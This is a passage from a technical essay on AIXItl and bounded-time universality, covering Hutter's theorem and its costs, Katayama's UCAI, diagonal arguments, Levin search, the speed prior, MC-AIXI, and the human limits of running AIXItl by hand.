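The result follows because each program p that meets the conditions remains after the setup and runs in every cycle. AIXItl picks the highest claim among the remaining programs, which can't be lower than p's.

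The theorem also gives the costs. The last column shows what they come to for some modest limits, ignoring constant factors.

| Cost | Order of growth | l = 100, t = 1,000,000, l_P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of AIXItl | log(l · t · l_P) | 37 bits, plus a fixed part |
| Setup | l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps | 10^307 steps |
| Each cycle | 2^l · t steps | 10^36 steps |

AIXItl is a short program because it doesn't store any of the policies it runs. It needs only the three limits, written as numbers, and a fixed logic system, proof checker and universal machine. Like Turing's rule for perfect chess, it is easy to write down but would take far too long to run. With these limits, a computer that does 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 billion years for one cycle, and a person working on paper would need even longer.

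The number of steps in a cycle depends heavily on l. With l = 20, a cycle takes about 10^12 steps, which is feasible. In 2000 Hutter noted that programmers had successfully applied Levin's search method to various problems despite the same exponential factor, so AIXItl might also work in toy environments. According to the web page for his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the factor is too large for a direct implementation but "can be reduced in various ways". In 2003 he expected that removing the factor entirely without giving up universality would almost certainly be very difficult.

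The setup takes even longer. A proof that p is valid has to state which program it is about, so it can hardly be shorter than p, and Hutter expects l_P to be much larger than l. With the limits in the table, AIXItl would have to act for more than 10^270 cycles before it had spent as much time acting as it spent on the setup. In theory, one can ignore the setup time as a constant because it doesn't grow with the number of cycles. *The New AI* calls the notation "somewhat misleading" because it hides slowdowns that may be huge. *Goedel Machines* criticises AIXItl on the same grounds and proposes a machine that starts with any strategy and rewrites its own code whenever it finds a proof that the change is worthwhile.

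### What the guarantee leaves out

In the theorem about AIXItl, "more intelligent" means "having a higher provable claim", so AIXItl doesn't have to match a policy that acts well but lacks a high provable claim. This is a weaker result than Hutter once suggested when he said that AIXItl can do every job as well as the best agent within its limits on length and time, apart from the factor of 2^l and the setup. If that summary were exactly right, AIXItl would have the relaxed form of bounded-time universality after the setup, with a slowdown factor of about 2^l.

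Hutter acknowledges this and offers a partial defence. He doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, any policy can find good actions without some way of justifying them. People also consider several possible reactions, estimate the consequences of each and choose the one that looks best. AIXItl does a crude version of this, using rigorous proofs instead of rough estimates and blind search instead of ideas.

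He may be right that good decisions usually involve some justification, but he concedes that this justification may not translate into the kind AIXItl needs. A chess player can justify a sacrifice by saying it exposes the opponent's king, whereas AIXItl requires a lower bound on reward, summed over all computable environments that fit the history. A neural network that has learned from millions of games can choose excellent moves without producing such a bound.

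The gap can be enormous even in a trivial game. The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes one that uses a hash function, which quickly turns a string into a code that is practically impossible to reverse. In each round, the agent sees the 512-bit code of a random 256-bit string. It chooses 0 or 1, gets a reward equal to its choice, and then sees the string. After a few rounds, anybody can see that it's best to always choose 1.

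To justify a claim in the current round, however, a policy needs environment programs that produce the code it has just seen. One such program contains the hidden string and computes the code from it, which takes about 256 bits. To find that string, the policy would have to try up to 2^256 possibilities. It could instead use programs that contain the code itself, but these need 512 bits, so they have only about 2^(−256) of the weight. A policy that always chooses 1 therefore does perfectly but can justify only a tiny fraction of its true value. AIXItl might still choose 1, because the other policies' claims would be just as small. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and a policy that chooses a worse action but is easier to justify could be selected instead.

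A valid policy may have no usable proof, either because the logic system contains no proof of its validity or because the shortest proof is longer than l_P. Raising l_P allows longer proofs, but each extra bit doubles the number of strings to check. A policy can make its validity simple to prove by checking its claim in every cycle and outputting 0 whenever it can't confirm the claim, but it has to do this checking within its t steps.

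Switching between programs causes a different problem. One program may steer the environment into a situation that only it can handle, and AIXItl may then switch to another. Hutter compares this with taking over somebody else's chess game, where continuing the other player's strategy is usually very difficult. Replacing a player between games is much easier, so he expects little trouble in environments that consist of separate episodes.

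Because it can switch programs, AIXItl can also collect less than the claim it acted on. Suppose that P3 is not among the candidates, and that P4's claim drops to 0 after the first cycle although P4 would still make the right choice every time. P4's original claim of 46/32 remains valid, since P4 would collect that much if AIXItl followed it to the end. But AIXItl will switch to any program with a positive claim, such as one that makes the right choice in the second cycle and the wrong one in the other eight. The validity condition allows this because it applies to each claim separately and doesn't require a program's later claims to be consistent with its earlier ones.

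These problems should shrink as the limits grow, because more policies will have time to find and justify high claims. Hutter expects AIXItl to approach AIXI's behaviour "in some sense" as t, l and l_P all go to infinity, but the theorem doesn't establish how close the two are for any particular limits.

### Katayama's UCAI

Katayama (2019) returns to averaging over environments in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*. His agent, Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), has no fixed time limit or maximum length for environment programs.

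UCAI avoids endless calculations by using a programming language in which every program finishes. Typed lambda calculi, a family of simple formal languages, have this property. One can therefore wait for program C's answer. Such a language can't express every computable environment, but it can express any program with a time limit, because a program that must stop after t steps always finishes.

There are still infinitely many environment programs to add up. UCAI starts with the shortest and stops when the rest can no longer change the decision. In a game of one cycle, suppose A gives "left" a weight of 4/32, B gives "right" 1/32, and all the other programs together weigh at most 2/32. Even if all their weight went to "right", "right" would reach only 3/32, so UCAI can go left without running them.

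The method needs digits that never change once UCAI has computed them, and ordinary binary digits don't allow this. For example, 1/3 is 0.010101… in binary and 1/6 is 0.001010…, and their sum is exactly 1/2. However many digits of the two numbers are known, the sum could still be slightly below or above 1/2, so its first digit can never be written down. Katayama therefore allows −1 as a digit alongside 0 and 1, which makes it possible to write 1 first and subtract a little later if necessary. He proves that with this notation UCAI can compute the value of each action to any desired precision.

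If two actions have exactly the same value, UCAI will compare their digits forever. Katayama solves this by changing the weight of each environment program by a tiny random amount, so that the probability of an exact tie is zero. UCAI then reaches a decision in every cycle with probability 1. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) instead favors accepting policies very slightly worse than the best, since trying to establish an exact tie "seems like a waste of resources".

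One could object that the real world might contain environments that UCAI's language can't express. Katayama replies that nobody should expect an environment to finish an unlimited calculation within one cycle. The environment can still contain a universal machine with a physical tape, as long as the machine does a limited amount of work per cycle. Such an environment could include Turing's clerk and the clerk's paper.

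The claim that UCAI is "more powerful than AIXItl" needs qualifying. Katayama describes AIXItl as an agent that limits the length and running time of environment programs, as do later accounts such as Rathi's *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). That description fits the time-limited mixture, and UCAI does consider a wider class of environments than the mixture. But AIXItl proper limits policies instead, and it has a guarantee about rivals that run within those limits. Katayama proves no such guarantee for UCAI.

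UCAI also has no useful bound on its running time. A program certain to finish may still take longer than the age of the universe, and nobody can predict how many programs UCAI will have to run before the decision is clear. If there is a deadline, UCAI can compare the digits it has so far and choose at random among the actions that are still tied. Katayama argues that this uses the time better than a fixed limit for each environment program. But UCAI plans by going through all possible futures, as the time-limited mixture does, so it has the same weakness at chess. Katayama concedes that UCAI has to simulate its environment many times in each cycle, and Rathi concludes that its computing time is as impractical as AIXItl's.

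## Can an agent match every rival within its own time limit?

The strict form of bounded-time universality gives an agent no more time than its rivals get. Hutter called a version with no limit on program length "the final goal" of AI, but he doubted that it exists because the corresponding predictor doesn't. Among the probability distributions that a computer can calculate within a given time, none does nearly as well as each of the others.

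Prediction is a good test of the strict form because it involves no planning. In each cycle, the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence, gets a reward of 1 if the guess is right, and then sees the bit.

### A sequence that does the opposite

Let P be any predictor that doesn't use chance and takes at most t steps per guess. One can construct a sequence for P as follows:

1. Run P before there are any bits, and make the first bit the opposite of its guess.
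2. Run P on that bit, and make the second bit the opposite of its new guess.
3. Continue in the same way forever.

P gets every bit wrong, but a program Q can get every bit right by running a copy of P and predicting the opposite. Legg uses this *diagonal argument* in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* to prove that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

For example, suppose P first guesses 0 and then guesses that each bit will match the one before. The opposite sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but it would have an opposite sequence of its own.

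Q does everything P does and then flips one bit. If P takes t steps and the flip takes d steps, Q takes t + d. With t = 1,000,000 and d = 10, that is 1,000,010 steps. Legg points out that flipping a bit takes little time by any reasonable measure, so the argument also applies to predictors with time limits. Q's code is also slightly longer than P's because of the extra instruction.

In the strict form, however, Q is ten steps over the limit and doesn't count as a rival. So far, the argument proves only that a predictor finishing in t − d steps can't match every rival that takes up to t steps, assuming Q also fits within l bits.

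Two much simpler rivals close this gap. One always guesses 0 and the other always guesses 1, so both are tiny and almost instantaneous. At any point in the opposite sequence, at least half of the bits so far are 0 or at least half are 1, so one of these rivals has guessed at least half of them correctly, while P has guessed none. P therefore fails the strict form, provided that the environment may take t + d steps to produce each bit. Giving P more time doesn't help by itself, because if P takes 100t steps, its opposite sequence takes 100t + d.

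Q predicts this sequence perfectly, so the argument doesn't show that any one sequence is hard for every predictor. Nor does it show that P will ever encounter its opposite sequence. If the shortest program for that sequence is 1,000 bits long, AIXI gives it a weight of 2^(−1,000), so failing on it hardly affects P's average score. The failure would matter more in a game against an opponent who had a copy of P and could work out each of its moves in advance.

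### Matching rivals on average

If "at least as well" instead refers to the weighted average of reward over all environments, as in the Legg–Hutter measure, the strict form is possible. Only finitely many programs have at most l bits, so among those that take at most t steps per cycle, at least one has the highest average.

This is close to Russell's bounded optimality and has the same practical weakness, because we can know that a best program exists without knowing which one it is. Hutter also wanted more than a good average. His ordering compares agents after every possible history, and the program with the best average at the start may be a poor choice halfway through a particular game.

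For agents that act, some averaging over environments seems unavoidable. In Hutter's pair of environments where the first action determines all later rewards, no agent can match both a rival that starts with "left" and one that starts with "right", however much time it has.

Which agent is best on average depends on the weights. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimization in 1997, show that every method does equally well on average if all possible problems count equally. For example, if all eight sequences of three bits are equally likely, every predictor gets an average of 1.5 bits right, because at each step, half of the sequences still possible continue with 0 and half with 1.

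This is about an average over all sequences, unlike the diagonal argument, which is about a single sequence on which a rival does much better. It also doesn't depend on computing time, since a predictor with unlimited time would still get 1.5 bits right. It no longer applies once sequences with short programs get more weight, as they do in AIXI. One can question whether the real world favours short programs, but the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out a best agent for a given weighting.

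### The time hierarchy theorem

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem* in 1965 by applying the diagonal argument to problems with yes-or-no answers. Roughly, the theorem is that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about n³ steps but not in about n², where n is the length of the input.

The proof uses a machine D that takes a program's text as input, runs the program on that text for a limited number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. Every program that finishes within the limit therefore disagrees with D on at least one input, so none solves the same problem as D.

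D defeats all the faster programs at once, whereas the opposite sequence defeats only P, but D needs a larger time margin. Q contains a copy of one particular program and needs extra time only for the flip, while D has to be able to simulate any program. On a standard machine with several tapes, simulation multiplies the time by roughly the logarithm of the number of steps, or about 20 for a million steps.

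Leshem (2026) proves a similar result for predictors in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*. The rivals are "primitive recursive", which roughly means that the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. There is a computable sequence on which each of these rivals is wrong half the time in the long run, while a more powerful predictor's error rate falls to zero.

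Leshem also constructs a predictor whose average loss, on every sequence, exceeds that of each primitive recursive rival by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. This predictor is not itself primitive recursive, because no primitive recursive predictor can do this.

### What a slowdown can buy

In the relaxed form, the agent may take c × t steps per cycle. This helps if the environments are also limited, so that each sequence comes from a program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per bit. The agent can run all of these roughly 2^l programs and predict the next bit by majority vote among those that still fit the history. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining programs, so the agent makes at most about l mistakes, however long the sequence is. For l = 20, that is about 20 mistakes, and the agent is about a million times slower than one of the programs. There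 is still a sequence that does the opposite of every guess the agent makes, but producing it takes more than t steps per bit, so it is not among the candidates.

If there is no limit on the environments, the agent can use chance instead. It runs every rival, gives more weight to those with better records and picks one at random according to the weights. With a million rivals and a million bits, the standard bound is that the agent makes, on average, at most about 2,600 more mistakes than the best rival. Legg notes that a sequence can still be built from whichever bits the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then guesses at most about half of them correctly, but the two constant rivals no longer have a large advantage over it.

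Matching every rival can require a longer program or more time. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate must be about n bits long. The majority-vote agent can be much shorter than l bits because it needs little more than the numbers l and t, but it takes 2^l times as long.

### Levin's universal search

Levin's universal search achieves the 2^ℓ guarantee for tasks with checkable answers. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each program p a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time, and stops when one outputs an answer that passes the check.

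Hutter (2002) also describes a simpler schedule in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program 3 runs on every eighth step, so if it needs 100 steps, it finishes at step 796 of the schedule.

Suppose the task is to find a number's prime factors, which one can check by multiplying them. Program A tries one divisor after another, while program B uses a cleverer method. The lengths here are made up, and real programs would be longer.

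| | A (12 bits) | B (30 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing time | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| Small number, running alone | 10,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Small number, within the search | 4.1 × 10^7 steps | 1.1 × 10^12 steps |
| Large number, running alone | 10^12 steps | 10^6 steps |
| Large number, within the search | 4.1 × 10^15 steps | 1.1 × 10^15 steps |

For the small number, the search gets its answer from A, although B is faster on its own. For the large number, it gets its answer from B, whose speed advantage now outweighs its tiny share of the time. The search never takes more than about 1.1 billion times as long as B, however large the number is. But the same slowdown recurs for every new number, because the search doesn't keep a record of which program worked.

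The guarantee doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the general problem of choosing actions to collect reward. An agent can't quickly check that an action is the best available, so AIXItl has to rely on proofs.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's 2002 algorithm avoids the factor of 2^ℓ. It applies to any problem with a precise formal specification, even if answers are hard to check, and it divides its computing time among three processes:

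- The first gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs and keeps every program that provably solves the problem and has a provable bound on its running time.
- The second also gets 10%. It calculates those bounds for the input at hand to find the program with the lowest one.
- The third gets 80%. It runs the best program found so far for 1 step, then starts again and runs the best one for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until one finishes.

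Let p be any program with the required proofs, and let t_p(x) be the bound on its running time for input x. Hutter proves that the algorithm takes at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

steps, where d_p and c_p don't depend on x. The 5 comes from the third process. By the time a run is long enough for p to finish, all the runs together have used at most 4 × t_p(x) steps, and doing this with 80% of the computing time takes 5 × t_p(x).

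Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n tables of numbers. The usual method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster known method takes steps proportional to n^2.81. In 2002 nobody knew whether a method proportional to n² log n existed. If one does, and has the required proofs, Hutter's algorithm will take at most about five times as long as that method on large enough tables, even if nobody has discovered the method.

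The extra steps are now in c_p, which is roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) × L² for a proof of L bits. With L = 1,000, c_p is about 10^309 steps. Suppose a 40-bit program solves a problem with checkable answers in 10^9 steps. Levin search is then guaranteed to finish within about 10^21 steps, and Hutter's algorithm within about 10^309. Even if we ignore d_p, Hutter's guarantee is better only when the program needs more than about 10^297 steps.

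The restriction to provable programs also keeps Hutter's result consistent with Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem. Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves one, there is another that is much faster. No algorithm can be within a factor of five of all the programs that solve such a problem. Hutter's result applies only to programs with proofs of correctness and running time.

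Hutter later noted that this approach could in theory remove the factor of 2^l from AIXItl's computation time, but would add an even larger additive term. It therefore doesn't help anyone who needs a decision soon.

### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* (2002) gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a variant in which a program's weight is 2^(−ℓ) divided by its running time, where ℓ is its length in bits. Running 1,024 times as long therefore reduces a program's weight as much as being ten bits longer.

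Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on this prior makes few mistakes on any sequence a program can produce in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. The number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of that length.

They also show that neither version of the prior is computable in polynomial time. The diagonal argument suggests why. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, its opposite sequence would also be computable in polynomial time, and the predictor would get every bit of that sequence wrong instead of just a few. The predictor is again slower than the programs it learns to predict.

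### What practical approximations give up

*Solomonoff induction* is the prediction half of AIXI. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's finding that no computable approximation of Solomonoff induction can have any of the original's optimality properties. Practical versions can therefore offer only weaker guarantees.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) presents the best-known early attempt, an agent called MC-AIXI. It considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs. It simulates only a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures, usually looking between 2 and 12 cycles ahead. It also makes some random moves, because it can't plan far enough ahead to see the benefit of exploring.

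In return, the agent is fast enough to use. Given enough experience and simulations, it came close to optimal play in eight small tasks on a workstation of the time. It needed 5,000 cycles of experience and 0.1 seconds of search per cycle for a four-square maze, and five million cycles of experience for simplified three-card poker. In a game where the agent had to listen for a tiger, stand up and then choose a door, it averaged 3.97 points per cycle, while a version with a simpler planner averaged −0.97.

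It also learned a version of the arcade game Pacman in which it couldn't see the whole maze. The game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It looked back 96 bits, less than four cycles of this game.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) concludes that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved", which seems too generous. Its theoretical guarantee covers environments whose rules don't change, where only the last n cycles matter and no mistake is permanent. Even for those environments, the paper admits that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". If a door code appears once and is needed 200 cycles later, an agent that looks back four cycles can't learn to use it, however simple the rule is.

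In *A Monte Carlo Algorithm for Universally Optimal Bayesian Sequence Prediction and Planning*, Di Franco (2010) proposed replacing AIXItl's proofs with random samples of neural networks that must answer when the environment requires it. The paper reports no experiments.

More recent work trains a network in advance, so most of the computing happens before the first decision. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trains networks on the output of randomly chosen programs. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) notes that in those experiments transformers, the type of network behind most language models, often learned best on sequences up to the training length but often did worst on longer ones, possibly because of how they encoded positions.

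In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) explain how a network can be excellent on average and still fail badly in rare cases. Suppose its total excess loss, compared with the ideal predictor, averages only 0.01 bits. After a history with a probability of one in a million, its next 10,000 guesses could be no better than coin tosses. Each guess adds at most one bit of excess loss, so this failure adds at most 10,000 bits times one millionth, or 0.01 bits, to the average. As in Suwandi's result, the extra error can double with each bit of the environment's complexity, but Li and Teng prove that its average over environments stays of order 0.01.

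Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large language model on internet text can count as a resource-limited approximation of universal compression. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good prediction doesn't show that a network gives shorter programs more weight. This is a fair objection to calling such models universal, but it doesn't show that they are bad at any particular task.

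Other work changes how AIXI plans. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every future. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which learns the value of actions directly, without a model of the environment. In the long run, AIQI provably comes as close to optimal as one likes, provided its hypotheses include the truth. But this guarantee covers only learning and doesn't limit computing time. Genewein and colleagues still describe algorithms with guaranteed convergence to AIXI as impractical.

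Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, gives up universality to gain speed. Her predictors work well on sequences built from a few repeated pieces. One example is the Thue–Morse sequence, which starts with 0 and grows by adding a copy of itself with every bit flipped, giving 01, then 0110, then 01101001. Twenty doublings give about a million bits, which about 40 rules for joining pieces can describe. Kosoy's bound on mistakes is proportional to the number of rules times the logarithm of the length, or roughly 800 here, ignoring a constant factor. The running time is nearly proportional to the length. However, the predictors have no similar guarantee of few mistakes on the binary digits of π, which a short program can generate but which have no known repetitive structure.

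Bounded-time universality can therefore mean several different guarantees, and an agent can meet one without meeting another. A computer a million times faster than its rivals can match all predictors about 20 bits long by running every one of them, but matching all 40-bit predictors this way would require a computer a trillion times faster. Any claim of bounded-time universality has to specify l, t and c, and whether the agent must match its rivals in every environment or only on average.

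## What would it take for a person with paper to run AIXItl?

AIXItl's instructions would fit on a few pages. Following them requires no talent, so almost anybody could begin.

Finishing is harder because, although paper can store what a person would forget, the person still works slowly, makes mistakes, loses concentration and eventually dies.

### Memory

*Working memory* is the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind while using it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven *chunks*. A chunk is anything a person has learned to treat as a unit, such as a familiar pair of words. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Nelson Cowan (2001) reviewed a wide range of experiments and argued that the limit is lower, at three to five chunks. One reason for the difference is that people silently repeat what they are trying to remember. Chen and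 Cowan prevented this repetition in an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, and people then recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or learned pairs.

*Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure the limit of working memory. But the clerk can carry out one step of Turing's procedure by holding three chunks in mind (the current state, the symbol in view and the rule that applies to them) and leaving everything else on paper.

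Long sums are hard to do in the head because the person has to remember each partial result while working on the next stage. Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and Vallée-Tourangeau (2016), in *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance*, tested how much a small external aid helps. They asked 52 psychology students to add eleven single-digit numbers as quickly as possible. For some sums the students kept their hands flat on the table, and for others they could move wooden tokens with the digits on them. In half of the trials they also had to keep repeating the word "the", which ties up part of working memory.

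| | Correct, hands still | Correct, with tokens | Time, hands still | Time, with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 56.0% | 63.5% | 38.1 s | 37.4 s |
| Repeating "the" | 26.9% | 44.6% | 41.5 s | 51.2 s |

The tokens clearly improved accuracy when the students' working memory was busy, but otherwise the improvement was small enough to be chance. They didn't make the students noticeably faster, and under the extra load the students took about ten seconds longer with the tokens than without them. A clerk probably gains more from paper than the students gained from tokens, since the students couldn't write down running totals.

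Psychologists call this use of the body or the surroundings to reduce mental work *cognitive offloading*. Setting reminders is another example. According to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, reminders can cut memory errors to a tenth or less in experiments, but each one takes time and effort to set. People also tend to offload more than they need to, according to *Get the unbalance right*.

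Offloading can also weaken a person's own memory of the material. In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025) let people save lists of words to use in a later test. Nobody could use the saved copy of the last list, which had 48 words in eight categories, but the experimenters had warned only half of the participants. The others, who were counting on the copy, took in less about both the individual words and the categories. This wouldn't stop a clerk from running AIXItl, because the procedure never requires recall, but the clerk might learn very little from years of doing it.

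### Speed

Paper doesn't make anyone think faster. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. They count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second.

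Tasks that involve little movement give similar results. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One champion at solving the cube blindfolded looked at it for about 5.5 seconds before starting, a rate of about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister's figures for other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to 30–50 bits a second for recognizing objects.

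A gifted clerk wouldn't be much faster. Zheng and Meister consider an artist who draws a whole city after a 45-minute helicopter flight. Even if the artist correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, that would be about 10,000 bits, or 4 bits per second of flight. They find the evidence for photographic memory weak, and point out that anyone who had it would win every memory contest.

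The figure of 10 bits is controversial. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person handles. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Following written rules is a conscious task, so the objection doesn't apply to the clerk.

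The number of steps a second also depends on the machine. If the clerk writes one of two symbols, moves in one of two directions and enters one of eight states, each step has 32 possible outcomes, or 5 bits. A clerk who handles 10 bits a second could then do about two steps a second. The students adding digits were slower, at nearly four seconds per addition. One step a second therefore seems a fair round figure, and perhaps a generous one for somebody who has to keep going for years.

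The clerk also can't run several programs at once. Zheng and Meister note that people can follow only one train of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. They suggest this limit evolved because the first brains steered a body towards food, and a body can take only one path at a time.

### Errors and attention

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of studies published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed in the data, 0.29% of the entries were wrong. When two people typed it in independently and a third settled disagreements, the error rate was 0.14%. Extracting data from medical records had an error rate of 6.57%. These are averages of very different results, and the studies didn't all count errors the same way, which alone can change a rate by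 a factor of two or more.

Safety engineers use similar figures to predict accidents. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, describe a method that starts with a typical error probability for each kind of task. This probability is 2% for quick routine tasks, and 0.04% for very familiar tasks that highly trained people do to the highest standard, with time to correct mistakes. The method multiplies the probability by up to 3 if nobody checks the work, and by up to 1.4 if the task has little meaning for the person doing it. Both conditions apply to a lone clerk running AIXItl, and at their maximum they raise 0.04% to about 0.17%. The result is rough because experts must judge how strongly each condition applies.

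Boredom is a familiar problem in calculating by hand. A president of Burroughs, which made adding machines, said that bookkeeping by hand was "not an occupation for the flagging spirit or the wandering mind".

A clerk who makes a mistake in 0.29% of steps has about a 5% chance of running a program for 1,000 steps without one. At an error rate of 0.04%, the chance is about 67%. A single mistake can ruin the rest of the run, because a wrong symbol or state may change every later step.

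AIXItl is especially sensitive to mistakes because it follows the program that outputs the highest estimate of its own value. The proof that a program never overstates its value applies only if the clerk runs the program correctly. If the clerk writes 400 instead of 40 as one program's estimate, AIXItl will probably follow that program. Among a million programs, the highest estimate could easily be the result of a clerical error.

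The clerk can catch mistakes by doing each step four times and accepting the result only if all four agree. If mistakes were independent, the work would take only about four times as long, and we would expect less than one undetected error in a billion steps. But mistakes are often not independent, since two people can easily misread the same untidy digit in the same way. If mistakes were independent, typing data in twice should be hundreds of times as accurate as typing it in once, but in Garza and colleagues' figures it is only about twice as accurate. Those figures come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is imperfect.

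### One cycle by hand

Suppose the clerk never sleeps, never makes a mistake and does one step a second. Suppose also that the constant factors in Hutter's running-time formulas are all 1. A cycle then takes 2^l × t seconds. With t = 1,000, each program gets just under 17 minutes. The last column of the table is for a computer that does 10^18 steps a second.

| l | Programs | Clerk | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
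| 4 | 16 | 4.4 hours | Less than a nanosecond |
| 10 | 1,024 | 12 days | Less than a nanosecond |
| 20 | 1 million | 33 years | 1 nanosecond |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^19 years | 38 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^25 years | 40 million years |

With l = 100, one cycle would take the clerk about 3 × 10^15 times the age of the universe. With l = 20, a cycle would take about 33 years, so a clerk who started at age 20 would take the first action at 53. With l = 22, it would take 133 years, so nobody could finish one. If the clerk worked 2,000 hours a year instead of day and night, even l = 20 would take about 146 years.

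At l = 20, storage is a smaller problem than time. The clerk has to keep each program's working notes from one cycle to the next, which takes about a million work tapes. At one sheet of paper per tape, the stack would be about 100 metres high and weigh about five tonnes. At l = 100, the paper would weigh about a thousand times as much as the Earth.

These figures assume that every string of l bits is a program that has passed the proof check. In practice, fewer would pass, so each cycle would be shorter. But the clerk has to do the check first. With l_P = 50, there are about 10^15 strings, and checking each one takes l_P², or 2,500, steps. That would take about 90 billion years and probably find nothing, because fifty bits is only about six typed characters, which is very little room for a proof. Somebody else could do the search in advance and give the clerk a list of programs, but the clerk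 would still have to run them.

A faster machine helps little, because doubling the speed adds only one bit to l. The computer in the table is 10^18 times as fast as the clerk, which adds about 60 bits, or fewer than eight typed characters. The economist William Nordhaus estimates in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that computers have improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, which would add between 41 and 46 bits.

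An early adding machine would add less than three bits. In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), Nordhaus cites a comparison that Burroughs published in 1909, in which a clerk with one of its machines did nine minutes' work in a minute and a half, a sixfold speedup. Burroughs had an obvious interest in the result, but even a machine ten times as fast would add only about three more bits.

Hiring more clerks has the same limitation. If everyone alive ran one program each, l could be about 33.

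### An environment that doesn't wait

In Hutter's formal model, the environment waits for the agent because each reads a tape that the other writes, and neither can read a symbol before it has been written. If the agent takes 33 years to write "left", the environment will be in the same state as if the agent had taken a second.

Real environments keep changing while the clerk computes. To represent this in the model, we can make each cycle last exactly one second and treat a late answer as "do nothing". With l = 20 and t = 1,000, the clerk would do nothing for about a billion cycles, and the first real action would respond to a situation from 33 years earlier.

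A rival program that takes 1,000 steps per decision could act about a million times while the clerk worked out one action, even if somebody ran the rival by hand at the same speed. The theorem about AIXItl compares the two agents cycle by cycle, as though the environment waited for both, so it doesn't guarantee that AIXItl will do well against this rival in real time.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the environment changes. Zheng and Meister suggest that people can manage with 10 bits a second because our ancestors settled in surroundings that change slowly enough for that rate. Snails and worms live in even slower surroundings, and a snail crossing a highway is in danger because things there change too fast for it.

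Some human decisions allow a lot of time. In a postal chess game with three days for each move, a clerk working without sleep could run AIXItl with l = 8 and t = 1,000. But eight bits can store only one typed character, so none of the 256 candidate programs could contain even the rules of chess unless the reference machine already had them built in.

An agent in the real world also has to survive until the calculation ends, unlike the robot whose battery went flat. Hutter notes that animals are helped by reflexes, innate behaviour and a protected childhood, which lasts for years in humans. The clerk already has these advantages, but they don't come from AIXItl. For example, the clerk stops for lunch because of hunger, not because the program with the highest claim output that action.

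### When the theorem covers the operator

Suppose the environment does wait for as long as the clerk needs. The clerk could then follow AIXItl's choices or act on personal judgement. AIXItl is worth following only if there is some reason to expect its choices to be at least as good as the clerk's own.

To apply Hutter's theorem to the clerk, we need a program that acts as the clerk would after any history. Let H be the shortest program that does this, outputs a claim in every cycle, and meets the theorem's conditions on time and proof.

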